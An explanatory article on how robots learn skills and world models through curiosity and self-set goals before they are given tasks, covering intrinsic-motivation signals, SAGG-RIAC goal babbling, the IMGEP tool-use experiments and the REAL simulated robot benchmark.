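# How robots learn skills and world models on their own before they are given tasks

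## The idea of learning before the task is known

Open-ended learning is a line of research in robotics and machine learning on systems that keep adding knowledge and skills without a fixed, assigned task. A robot that learns this way explores first and receives its tasks later. Suppose a household robot with one arm, a gripper and a camera arrives in a kitchen on Sunday, and its owner will not give it a task until Monday. The kitchen has a table, a shelf, a drawer, some cups and a television that someone left on, and the robot must choose what to practise in the meantime.

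Engineers usually build a robot for a job chosen in advance. They write a reward function (a rule that scores the robot's behaviour on that job) and train the robot until its score is high. This suits factories, where the job rarely changes. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) points out that homes are harder, because a robot that helps to tidy kitchens will meet layouts and objects that nobody could list at design time. The paper favours having the robot build up a range of skills in the place where it will work, before anyone gives it a task.

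### Two phases

To study this, researchers divide the robot's time into two phases. In the *intrinsic phase*, the robot explores and learns with no task, goal or reward from outside, and no information about the tasks it will be given later. In the *extrinsic phase*, people assign those tasks and measure how well the robot performs them.

The two phases are named after two kinds of motivation. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes extrinsic motivations as those that drive an animal towards material resources such as food, or a robot towards its user's goals. Their benefits come almost immediately. Intrinsic motivations drive the acquisition of knowledge and skills, which bring benefits only when the animal or robot later uses them to get something else. This delay makes it hard to tell whether a given form of curiosity was useful. Researchers can find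 out by stopping the exploration at some point, assigning tasks and counting the successes. The phases are kept separate mostly for this measurement. Baldassarre notes that the two kinds of motivation often operate at the same time, as when a robot learns to handle an object in the middle of a job.

Four terms recur in almost all of this work. A *goal* is an internal representation of a state of the world that the robot tries to reach, such as a picture of the cup on the shelf. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a controller that chooses an action based on the current state and a goal, so one controller can serve many goals, including ones the owner gives it later. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will happen if the robot takes a given action, such as pulling the drawer handle. *Competence* is how reliably or how closely the robot reaches a given goal. One can measure it as the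 share of attempts that succeed, or as the remaining distance between the cup and its target position.

Cartoni and colleagues observe that several well-known curiosity-driven systems explore well but never learn a goal-conditioned policy. If a person showed such a system a picture of the arrangement they wanted, someone would still have to build a component that turns the picture into a reward function.

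*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open-ended learning from three research programmes with similar names. Lifelong learning is largely about keeping old skills intact while adding new ones, since neural networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. Continual learning means learning from a stream of data rather than a fixed dataset. Curriculum learning means working through tasks from easiest to hardest, usually in an order a designer fixed in advance.

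*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. Under one formal definition, a continual learner could switch forever among the same few behaviours as its surroundings change, without adding anything new. The paper therefore defines open-endedness by novelty. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any moment, the process will later produce something that this observer counts as new. No finite experiment can confirm that a process meets this definition, yet a machine that counts to ever larger numbers meets it for a lenient observer. The two-phase test measures how useful a long period of unguided learning turned out to be, which is probably closer to what the owner of a kitchen robot would want to know. Sigaud and colleagues accept that it does not measure open-endedness in their sense.

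### The objective, and why the robot cannot compute it

Cartoni and colleagues write down what the free day is for as a formal objective. For a finite list of possible goals, it comes in two steps:

$$V_{\theta}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ R(g) \right]$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{g} \tau(g)\, V_{\theta}(g)$$

The first line defines $V_{\theta}(g)$, the reward the controller can expect on a single goal $g$. $R(g)$ is the total reward the robot earns in the extrinsic phase when someone asks for that goal; it might be 1 if the cup ends up exactly in place, and less the further off it lands. The goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a|s,g,\theta)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$, where $\theta$ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages the reward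 over the different ways an attempt can go.

Next comes $\tau(g)$, the probability distribution over the goals that people might set. The second line multiplies each goal's expected score by its probability and adds up the results, so a goal that owners request often carries more weight than a rare one. Finally, $\arg\max$ picks out the parameters with the highest average, and $\theta^*$ is the name for them. (The best policy also depends on how long the robot has for each goal, a complication that Cartoni and colleagues leave out for simplicity.)

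The robot must find $\theta^*$ during the intrinsic phase, without access to $\tau(g)$ or any of the goals. It cannot calculate the quantity it should maximise, or estimate it by trial and error, because nobody scores its attempts until the learning is over. Any rule it uses to choose what to practise therefore depends on an assumption about what people will later ask it to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that Monday's tasks are either opening drawers or stacking cups. One robot spends all of Sunday on drawers and reaches a success rate of 0.9 on drawers and 0.1 on cups. A second robot divides its time and reaches 0.6 on both, so it averages 0.6 whatever the mix of tasks. If nine in ten requests are for drawers, the first robot averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its average falls to 0.5 with an even mix, and to 0.18 if nine in ten requests are for cups. The better way to spend Sunday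 therefore depends on $\tau(g)$, and the robot has no evidence about which $\tau(g)$ it faces.

The physics of the kitchen and the objects in it stay the same from one phase to the next, and Cartoni and colleagues point out that any knowledge the robot carries over must depend on this. A drawer that slides open before the robot is given tasks will still slide open afterward. Knowing how objects move is relevant to many tasks, which is a fair argument for spending part of the day learning a world model, even though no owner will ever ask the robot for a prediction.

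Learning before the task is known is a much safer bet in a small world. In a laboratory scene with a few objects on a table, there is little to learn, so most of what the robot learns has a decent chance of matching a later request. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues warn that this doesn't hold in real homes and workplaces, where there is no obvious limit to what a robot could learn. A robot could spend the whole day learning new things in one corner of the kitchen and still fail at everything its owner wants.

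### Three signals that stand in for the missing tasks

The robot cannot measure its future usefulness, so it needs a substitute it can measure now. Such a substitute, called an *intrinsic motivation*, is a learning signal computed from the robot's own experience. Baldassarre sorts the main ones into three families by whether they track knowledge held in the controller's memories, predictors or skills.

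**Novelty** compares the present situation with what the robot has already met. A simple illustrative version gives a bonus that shrinks with the number of earlier visits $N(s)$ to a state $s$:

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)+1}}$$

A state the robot has never seen gets a novelty score of 1, a state it has seen three times gets 0.5, and one it has seen ninety-nine times gets 0.1. Hardly any two camera images are identical, so a literal count would stay at zero. Baldassarre describes two remedies. One estimates a count from how often similar images have occurred. The other trains a neural network to imitate the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and frozen. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar images and better on familiar ones, so its error can serve as the novelty score.

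**Surprise** compares what happened with what the world model predicted. If the model $f$ takes state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and predicts the next state, the signal is the size of the error:

$$r_{\text{surprise}} = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert$$

Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse. A cup that the robot has seen a hundred times is not novel, but it is surprising if it rolls left when the model predicted that it would stay put.

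**Competence improvement** concerns goals. The robot compares its present competence $C$ at goal $g$ with its competence some time ago:

$$r_{\text{competence}} = C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)$$

Suppose the robot placed a cup on the shelf in 2 of 10 attempts this morning and in 6 of 10 this afternoon. The signal is 0.4. It is 0 for a light switch that the robot already hit 10 times out of 10 in the morning, and also 0 for a jar lid that it has never managed to unscrew. The robot therefore turns away, for now, from goals it has mastered and from goals that are beyond it. But this family of methods requires goals, and in the intrinsic phase only the robot can supply them.

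One can compute the same difference for the world model, as its prediction error before practice minus its error after. Baldassarre classifies this quantity under prediction, while much of the literature calls it *learning progress*. Here, learning progress means the recent change in either competence or prediction error. Other signals include *ensemble disagreement*, the spread between the predictions of several world models.

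### A noisy screen and a drawer

The television shows the difference between surprise and progress most clearly. Suppose it displays random noise, and the robot's prediction error on it is 0.9. More watching will not reduce the error, because the next frame does not depend on anything the robot could learn. The robot's error on the drawer starts at 0.8. It falls to 0.5 after one session of pulling at the drawer and 0.35 after two, then stays at 0.3 from the third session on.

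A robot that seeks surprise goes to the screen, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. Practising anything else makes that activity less surprising, so the robot can stay at the screen indefinitely. Seeking novelty leads to the same problem if the robot counts raw images, because each frame of noise is an image it has never seen, so $N(s)$ is always 0 and the bonus is always 1.

Learning progress, the drop in error, reverses the ranking and puts the drawer above the screen. The error on the screen stays at 0.9, so progress there is always 0. On the drawer, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over three sessions, by 0.3 in the first, 0.15 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The robot works on the drawer while the error is still falling. Once it levels off, the robot has no more reason to stay there than at the screen.

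However, Baldassarre describes the improvement in prediction error as a noisy signal that adjusts slowly. If successive readings on the screen vary between 0.88 and 0.92, the robot can record "progress" of 0.04 purely by chance, about as much as its real progress in the third drawer session. It has to average over many attempts to get a reliable difference, and attempts with a physical arm take time.

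Another workaround keeps the surprise signal and takes less computation. The designer trains a second network to guess which action the robot took, given the states before and after. To do this well, the network has to pick out features of the scene that the robot's actions affect, and it can ignore the rest. If the robot then measures its surprise on those features instead of raw pixels, the television mostly stops affecting the surprise signal. Baldassarre describes such a system that learned to play a Mario video game with very sparse rewards. The workaround would presumably be less effective if the robot could use the remote control, because the picture would then depend partly on the robot's actions.

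### Where the idea came from

The shift from rewarding surprise to rewarding progress is more than thirty years old. In an overview of his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) describes a 1990 design that gave the controller intrinsic reward in proportion to its world model's prediction errors, and a 1991 design that instead rewarded expected *improvements* in prediction. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presents the later system, which had four networks. It used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward which actions are worth taking, to seek out situations where the world model's predictions were likely to become more reliable. Schmidhuber tested it on a small scale, without a robot, in an artificial environment with built-in randomness, the first form of the noisy screen problem. He reported that it could outperform earlier systems that trained their world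 models by ad-hoc means such as random search.

A second source of the idea is developmental robotics, which is modelled on how children develop. Sigaud and colleagues trace the field to a programme that Juyang Weng and others set out around 2000. Its aim was to build machines that learn through their own sensors and effectors throughout their lifetimes, and whose tasks are unknown when they are programmed.

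*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) brought the two strands together with a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which pushes a robot towards situations in which its learning progress is greatest. The same group, then at Sony's Computer Science Lab in Paris, tried it on a real robot. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues report that the robot concentrated on situations neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and that its activities grew more complex in a sequence no one had scripted.

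A thought experiment in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains where such a sequence comes from. A robot can choose among four activities. It can already predict the outcome of one, and another is too hard for it to learn to predict. The other two are learnable, one faster than the other. If the robot chooses by learning progress, it skips the first two, practices the activity where its predictions improve fastest, and moves to the slower one when that progress levels off. The resulting order resembles a curriculum, although nobody designed it. The robot must also choose partly at random, because it can only discover that an activity has become learnable by trying it occasionally.

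### How the signals go wrong

Learning progress deals with the noisy screen, but other problems remain. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) lists the failures that researchers now recognise. It is a single-author tutorial and research agenda, and its experiments are only proposed, so it is more useful as a list of problems than as evidence for any solution.

Belikov calls one of these failures "camping on a toy". It affects signals that reward the robot for gaining information about the state of the world or for having control over it. A robot rewarded for information can get stuck throwing a fair die. It doesn't know which face will come up until it throws, so every throw, even the thousandth, yields ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, of information (a nat is a unit somewhat larger than a bit). A robot that maximises control can get stuck in the same way at a switch with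 many settings, which is easy to operate and always responds. Belikov doubts that any change to the robot's own objective can solve this, and proposes changing the environment instead. The robot would have a limited store of energy, and its movements would become erratic as the store ran down, so it would have to leave the switch to recharge. His proposed experiment would have to measure, among other things, whether the robot then did something more worthwhile or went straight back to the switch.

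Another failure can occur when programmers rescale novelty scores within each batch of recent episodes, which they often do to keep the numbers in a convenient range. For example, three episodes in an early batch might score 10, 20 and 30 for novelty, and three in a much later batch might score 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its spread gives both batches the same scores. The robot is then rewarded as much as before for being slightly less repetitive than its own recent average, even as its exploration shrinks to almost nothing.

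In *skill discovery*, the robot learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without reward or explicit goals, and a classifier tests whether the states show which behaviour is running. This approach also has a weakness, because the test can be far too easy to pass. An arm can pass it by waving in several different patterns. In Belikov's other example, a robot starts at the centre of a disc and each skill takes a small step in its own direction. The classifier identifies every skill, but the robot never gets anywhere near the edge. He suggests adding a reward for distance from states the robot has already visited, since a second signal can sometimes make up for what the first misses.

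These are all failures to explore well, but even a signal that worked perfectly would contain no information about the owner. Prediction errors fall the same way whether the robot studies the cutlery drawer or the contents of a visitor's handbag. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues list searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects and entering a forbidden room among the things a robot with only intrinsic motivations might do on its free day.

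## Robot arms that set their own reaching goals

A robot can set its own goals by *goal babbling*. It picks an outcome, tries to produce it and learns from whatever happens. If the kitchen robot tries to push a cup to the right but knocks it to the left, it has still recorded a movement that pushes cups to the left. It can reuse that movement the next time it picks a goal on that side.

The older method is *motor babbling*, in which the robot sends random commands to its motors and records the results. On an arm with many joints, most of this effort is wasted. An arm with 15 joints has 15 angles to set, but the position of its hand on a tabletop takes only two numbers. With ten settings per angle, the arm has 10¹⁵ postures. If the tabletop is divided into 100 squares, an enormous number of those postures put the hand in the same square. Roboticists call such an arm *redundant*. Baranes and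 Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, describe the result of babbling on such an arm as learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of how to push it in ten directions.

Many random commands also do nothing useful. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) give the example of a wheeled robot in a room with a ball, where most controller settings make the robot move without ever touching the ball.

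To carry out requests, the robot needs an *inverse model*, which takes a desired outcome and returns a command that should produce it. Goal babbling suits learning an inverse model because one good command per outcome is enough, and the robot spreads its practice over outcomes and can ignore most of the redundant commands.

### The algorithm, step by step

The best-known early algorithm is SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity). *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration for Active Motor Learning in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2010) introduced it, and the 2013 paper describes it in full.

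The designer first chooses a *goal space*, the set of outcomes the robot may aim for. For an arm, this can be a rectangle of hand positions, many of them out of reach. The robot picks a point in the rectangle and tries to move its hand there. It uses stored movements from similar postures to estimate how small changes in the joint angles will move the hand, then takes a small step towards the goal. If the hand doesn't move as predicted, the robot makes a few small random movements to improve its estimate for that posture, then continues. The attempt ends when the hand reaches the goal or the robot has made the maximum number of movements allowed.

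The robot then scores its competence:

$$C = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{start}, y_g)}$$

Here $y_{start}$ is where the hand started, $y_g$ is the goal, $y_f$ is where the hand ended up, and $D$ is the distance between two points. An attempt that reaches the goal exactly scores 0. If the hand starts 40 cm from the goal and stops 10 cm from it, the score is −0.25. If the hand ends up farther from the goal than it started, the robot records −1.

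The goal space begins as a single region. Once the robot has attempted a set number of goals there (50 in one of the arm experiments), the algorithm splits the region in two, and it later splits the resulting regions the same way. For each split, it generates several random cuts and keeps the one that best separates areas with different rates of progress, favoring cuts that leave plenty of attempted goals on both sides.

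Each region has an *interest* value, which is its recent learning progress. The algorithm takes the last $\zeta$ attempts in the region and compares the older half with the newer half:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left| \sum_{\text{older half}} C - \sum_{\text{newer half}} C \right|}{\zeta}$$

The absolute value means falling competence counts as much as rising competence. If part of the arm breaks and the robot starts missing goals it used to reach, it goes back to practise them.

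To pick its next goal, the robot usually follows one of three rules, chosen at random. In 70% of cases it selects a region according to interest and takes a random goal inside it. In 20% it takes a random goal from anywhere in the goal space. In the remaining 10% it selects a region by interest and then a goal close to the one it did worst on. When interest decides, the probability of region $n$ is

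$$P_n = \frac{\text{interest}_n - \min_i(\text{interest}_i)}{\sum_i \left(\text{interest}_i - \min_j(\text{interest}_j)\right)}$$

### An example with three regions

Suppose the goal space has three regions of equal size and $\zeta$ is 10. The robot has mastered the first region, which is around its hand's rest position. It is still learning to reach positions in the second, which is close to its shoulder. The third is beyond the length of its arm.

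| Region | Average score, older five attempts | Average score, newer five attempts | Interest | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Learnable | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 86.7% |
| Impossible | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 6.7% |

In the learnable region, the older scores add up to −4 and the newer ones to −2. The difference is 2, and dividing by 10 gives an interest of 0.2. The other two regions have an interest of 0, so this one receives all of the 70% and the 10%. The remaining 20% is split evenly among the three regions, adding 6.7 percentage points to each. If the robot chose its goals at random, it would spend two thirds of its time on positions it had mastered or could never reach.

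Real scores fluctuate, so the mastered region might get an interest of 0.02 by chance. The shares would then be about 79% for the learnable region, 14% for the mastered one and 7% for the impossible one. Small errors in measuring progress therefore waste some practice time but don't overturn the ranking.

The absolute value also caused a problem in one of Baranes and Oudeyer's simulations. Early on, some regions were mostly out of reach but contained a small corner that the arm had already mastered. The robot's average competence in these regions started high and fell as it tried more distant goals. This fall counted as interest, so for a while the robot practised almost entirely on positions it could not reach. Further cuts then separated the reachable corners from the rest, and the robot stopped concentrating on unreachable positions.

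### Arms, a quadruped and a fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer ran their main comparison on a simulated arm with 15 joints. They measured how close the hand came to 100 test positions chosen independently of the robot's exploration. They also tested random goals, random motor commands, and RIAC, an earlier algorithm that uses progress in prediction to choose motor commands.

When the goal space was about as large as the arm's reach, both goal-based methods beat both command-based methods. Choosing by learning progress worked better than choosing at random for goals, but worse for commands. Most of the benefit in this test evidently came from exploring outcomes rather than commands.

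Random goals lose much of their advantage when many of them are impossible. When the goal space was more than nine times the size of the reachable area and the arm had only seven joints, random motor commands did better than random goals for much of the run. When the goal space was about 100 times larger than the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently. At about 400 times, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random motor commands. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

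The quadruped, also simulated, had 12 motorised joints. Each joint followed a wave whose size and timing the robot could set, so a command had 24 numbers. The goal was a position and heading after a fixed time. After 10,000 trials, robots using random commands had moved at most 2.5 units sideways, an awkward direction for this body. With SAGG-RIAC, the robot moved up to 7.5 units sideways. It also reached the 100 test goals more accurately than with any of the other three methods, and the difference was visible after 1,000 trials.

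In the fishing experiment, a simulated arm with four joints swung a rod with a flexible line, which is very hard to model by hand. Each goal was a spot on the water where the float should land. SAGG-RIAC was more accurate than random commands after 1,000 successful casts and reached parts of the water that random casting had missed. But after 6,000 casts, its errors rose slightly for a time because the robot had discovered new ways of reaching spots it had already mastered, and its inverse model initially mixed up the old and new movements.

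All of these comparisons were simulated. Baranes and Oudeyer also tried the algorithm on a physical arm with eight joints and cheap motors that were off by an average of 20% on each movement. The goal space was the whole view of an overhead camera, more than three times the area the arm could reach. After 57 goals, the robot was choosing mostly reachable positions. This shows that the method can tolerate noisy hardware, but not how much time it saved, because no competing method was tested on the same arm.

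### A torso that learns to use one object to move another

Many household jobs are less direct than positioning a hand because the robot must move one object with another, and random movements rarely produce such chains of events. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer extended goal babbling to these cases with a general scheme called *intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes*. A goal can be any score that the robot can compute from a whole movement, such as "push the ball to this spot while using little energy". The robot stores each attempt and can later score it against any other goal without moving again.

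Forestier, Portelas and colleagues expanded the paper in 2022 with a larger set of experiments. They placed a 3D-printed humanoid torso in front of two joysticks. The right joystick controlled a small toy robot, which could push a tennis ball. A fast ball switched on lights, and a ball that touched the edge of its arena set off a sound. The torso moved only its left arm, which had four joints and a hook at the end. It received readings for 15 objects, including its own hand, without being told which were tools. Eight of the objects were distractors that it could not affect.

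The robot first chose an object according to its recent progress in moving it, and then a random goal for that object. To attempt the goal, it recalled the stored movement that had come closest and slightly varied only the part after the object had started to move, because a small change near the beginning could make the hand miss the joystick.

Practising with one object sometimes led the robot to the next. Random arm movements hit the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. Practising with the left joystick led the hand to the right joystick in 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy robot in 23%. Guided by learning progress, the robot went through these stages without anyone specifying the order.

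Forestier and colleagues measured exploration by dividing each object's possible positions into a grid and counting the cells the robot had reached by the end of a run. The table gives the median percentages of cells reached.

| How the robot chose what to practise | Right joystick | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random arm movements | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goals for the ball only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
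| Goals for a randomly chosen object | 11 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Goals for objects with high learning progress | 18 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Objects in an order fixed by an engineer | 17 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The robots that practised only with the ball almost never moved it, because they never learned to use the joystick. Even if an owner had known in advance that the task would involve the ball, letting the robot explore everything would have worked better. Robots guided by learning progress also did about as well as those that followed the engineer's curriculum. They clearly outperformed robots that chose at random on the joysticks, but only slightly on the ball, at 1.1% against 1.0%.

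The size of that lead depends on how many distractors there are. In a simpler two-dimensional simulation, Forestier and colleagues ran both methods with and without distractors. Choosing objects at random worked about as well as choosing by progress when there were no distractors, but it became less effective when they were present, while the progress-based method remained effective. The version with distractors is probably the better guide to real kitchens, which are full of things a robot can't move.

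Forestier and colleagues also tested whether learners could do assigned tasks, which is a separate ability from covering more of the grid. They used a *Minecraft* world where the learner had to find a pickaxe, break through blocks and push a cart along a track. After training, they assigned it 1,000 random cart positions. The learner that used progress reached a median of 11% of them, compared with 9% for random choice (a difference that was not statistically significant), 17% for the engineer's curriculum and none for a learner that had practised only with the cart. Self-directed practice helped with the assigned tasks, but the learners still could not reach most of the positions.

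This kind of learning can require little computing power. The robot in the 2017 version learned on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer. The time needed for physical movement is a bigger constraint. Each of that robot's movements lasted five seconds, so at that pace the 100,000 trials of the later comparison would take almost six days of continuous motion. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues built six copies of the set-up and ran them in parallel.

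### Where the goal space comes from

The main objection to these experiments is that the designers supplied the goal space. Baranes and Oudeyer chose hand positions, headings and places on the water as the outcomes worth learning. Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer provided the goal representation in their robot experiment, although the robot did not know which goals were possible. The torso received separate readings for every object, so it never had to pick out objects in an image. The designers had therefore already made some of the assumptions about future tasks that the robot was supposed to do without.

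It is hard to tell how much this help contributed. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues tested a "flat" version in which each goal specified the state of all the objects at once, and the torso then explored little besides its own hand. But the flat version also lacked the rule that protects the start of a movement. In the two-dimensional simulation, removing only that rule from the full system cut the median coverage of one tool from 62% to 13%, close to the flat version's 11%. The rule may therefore explain most of the difference, at least in that simulation.

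Alternatively, a robot can find its goals by noticing what it can change. *GRAIL* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2016) describes an architecture that detects changes in the environment, forms a goal from each one, selects a goal to pursue, and generates its own learning signal when it succeeds. The researchers tested it on a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid, in four scenarios that involved reaching for things in three dimensions. *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (Robohub, 2016), an article by two of GRAIL's designers, shows a simulated robot with spheres that light up when touched. If the robot's hand brushes a dark sphere and lights it up, the robot can store the change and later try to repeat it.

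GRAIL uses two kinds of intrinsic motivation. In a synopsis of their research, Santucci, Mirolli and Baldassarre explain that their models use prediction-based signals to generate goals and competence-based signals to decide which skill to practise. An unexpected light can therefore create a goal, but the robot keeps practising switching the light on only while it is getting better at it.

This removes the need for a list of goals, but the designers still determine which changes the robot can detect. Schillaci and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories* that GRAIL encoded both its visual input and its goals as binary images, whose pixels are either on or off, and that its world contained only a few round objects. A binary image can record that a sphere lit up, but it would be little use for telling a clean cup from a dirty one. GRAIL also can't make a change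 its goal until that change has happened once, whereas SAGG-RIAC can aim for a position that its hand has never reached.

Other researchers have tried to make robots learn the goal space itself. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), the learner builds its representation of goals from observations, including observations of another agent acting in the same world. Researchers don't have to list the relevant coordinates, but they still have to arrange for the learner to see useful things. Later robots have sampled their goals as images.

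*A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (2025) introduces H-GRAIL, a hierarchical successor to GRAIL that also tries to combine these abilities in one system. The paper criticises most earlier approaches for tackling isolated problems, when a robot that learns on its own has to deal with several at once.

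## The REAL benchmark, where the tasks come after the learning

These robots are hard to compare because each group chose its own robot body, goals and measure of success. The Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning competition (REAL) gives every entrant the same simulated robot and the same test. GOAL-Robots, a European research consortium, first ran it in 2019.

*An open-ended learning architecture to face the REAL 2020 simulated robot competition* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes the second edition. The robot has an arm with seven joints, a gripper with touch sensors, and a camera that looks down on a table with a shelf. It works with one to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. In the intrinsic phase, the robot has 15 million time steps of 5 milliseconds each, or 20.83 simulated hours, with no goals or rewards. The extrinsic phase has 50 trials. Before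 each one, the simulator moves the objects to new positions and gives the robot a picture of the goal arrangement. The robot then has 10,000 steps, or 50 seconds, to reproduce it.

These 50 pictures stand in for $\tau(g)$, the distribution of goals that people might set. Of these, 25 require only moving things across the table, 15 involve the shelf, and 10 allow any position and any orientation. A robot that can only push things on the table can therefore complete at most about half of the goals.

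Nobody puts the objects back during the intrinsic phase. Cartoni and colleagues write that this turned out to be one of the most important parts of the challenge, though it might look like a minor technical detail. If the cube returned to the same spot after every push, the robot could try twenty pushes from there and compare the results. Without resets, each push that moves the cube changes the starting position for the next one, so early on the robot keeps facing situations it has not seen before. The team often used resets while developing its system but left those runs out of the results, since a real robot would need a helper to put the objects back.

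### What entrants may not build in

Anyone who has read a description of the test could write a reward function for grasping a cube and carrying it around. The robot would probably score better, but the score would no longer measure what it had learned on its own. The rules on the *NeurIPS 2019* page of AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, forbid entrants to train a robot on the scoring function or any variant of it. The organisers call this the Golden Rule. An entry with a reward function tailored to the challenge cannot win either. Robots may use curiosity, self-generated goals and other signals that they compute from their own experience.

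The first round, in 2019, was more lenient. Entrants trained their robots at home, submitted the finished controllers, and could use ready-made software to recognise and locate objects. In the second round, the organisers ran both phases themselves. They also had to check the code, because you can't tell from a score whether a robot learned to push cubes or its programmer wrote the push.

The later version of the benchmark has several levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the robot receives the coordinates of each object and has a ready-made pushing action, so it only has to choose where on the table the push starts and ends. At the hardest level, it receives raw camera images of 320 by 240 pixels and has to set its own joint angles. Random joint movements rarely touch anything. Cartoni and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which the robot has to act on objects to learn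 what they look like, but has to know where they are to act on them.

### How the score works

For each trial, the benchmark measures how far each object ended up from its target and adds up the results:

$$M_g = \sum_{o=1}^{n} e^{-c \lVert p_o^* - p_o \rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects, $p_o^*$ is the target position of object $o$, and $p_o$ is its position at the end of the trial. The organisers chose the constant $c$ so that an object 10 cm from its target earns 0.25. That makes $c = \ln 4 / 0.10$, or about 13.9 per metre, so an object's score halves with every 5 cm of distance from its target. An object exactly in place earns 1, and one 20 cm away earns about 0.06. The final score is the average over the 50 trials, so it can't exceed 1 with one object or 3 with three.

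The formula favours precision. Moving a cube from 40 cm to 20 cm from its target adds less than 0.06, while moving it the last 5 cm adds 0.5. Robots that behave very differently can also get the same average score. A robot that always leaves the cube 10 cm from its target scores 0.25, and so does a robot that places it perfectly in a quarter of the trials and leaves it far away in the rest.

A score like this can also come from luck. If an object starts near its target, the robot earns points by leaving it alone, and this decided the first round in 2019. The highest score, 0.235, came from controllers that stood still, according to AIcrowd's *round 1 completed*, a forum post by the organisers. Random movement scored about 0.100, because it pushed objects away from positions that were already earning points. Two teams used neither method, and one of them reached 0.134 after the deadline.

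The second round began with a month to go. The final leaderboard has a top score of 0.242, followed by three entries tied at 0.235. AIcrowd's list of submissions breaks that 0.235 down into 0.352, 0.330 and 0.021, which appear to be the scores for table goals, shelf goals and goals with free orientation. If so, doing nothing scored relatively well on table and shelf goals but poorly on goals with free orientation.

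*REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the competition had 75 subscribers and 6 finalists. The paper attributes the competition's difficulty to the number of problems a robot had to solve together, including exploring, recognising objects and remembering old skills while learning new ones. Researchers usually study these problems one at a time.

### REAL-X, step by step

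The organisers then built a system called REAL-X as a starting point for later entrants. Its explorer chooses what to do in the intrinsic phase, its abstractor decides which situations to treat as the same, and its planner uses the stored experience to reach the assigned goals.

The explorer performs 15,000 actions, each lasting five seconds. Every action starts and ends with the arm pointing straight up, out of the camera's view. The robot stores each action and what the table looked like before and after it. In the basic version it picks its actions at random. Only about one push in six moves the cube by more than a centimetre.

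The cube will almost never return to the exact position where a stored action began, so the robot needs some tolerance to reuse the action. If the tolerance is too loose, the robot will use actions in places where they have a different effect. Cartoni and colleagues derive the tolerance from the robot's experience. For each coordinate, the abstractor lists how much every action changed it, sorts the changes by size, and picks 200 of them at equal intervals, from the smallest to the largest. Each becomes the threshold for one level of abstraction. The smallest is a sensible lower limit because the robot has no action that could move the cube by less. With a threshold above the largest, even the robot's strongest push would count as having changed nothing.

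For example, suppose a robot has made only five pushes, which moved the cube 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 4 and 12 cm in one direction. (The first three missed, and those tiny changes are measurement noise.) In a trial, the cube lies 3 cm from where the 12 cm push began. With a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 cm, the robot treats the two positions as different places and can't use the 12 cm push. With a threshold of 4 cm, it treats them as the same place, so it can use the push. If the cube then lands 3 cm from its target, the robot scores 0.66 for the trial.

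The planner starts at the strictest level and searches for a chain of up to ten stored actions that leads from the present arrangement to the one in the picture. If it finds none, it moves to the next level, and it abandons the goal if the loosest level also fails. The robot carries out only the first action of a plan, then looks at the table again and replans, since pushes don't always go as expected. In the tests with known object positions, workable plans started to appear at around level 170 of 200, where the threshold is about 1 cm and the failed pushes drop out.

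A programmer could also set one tolerance by hand. Cartoni and colleagues tried four settings, which scored between 0.040 and 0.212, while the automatic method scored 0.216. The best manual setting was almost as good, but they found it by comparing scores on the assigned tasks, and a robot has no such scores during its intrinsic phase.

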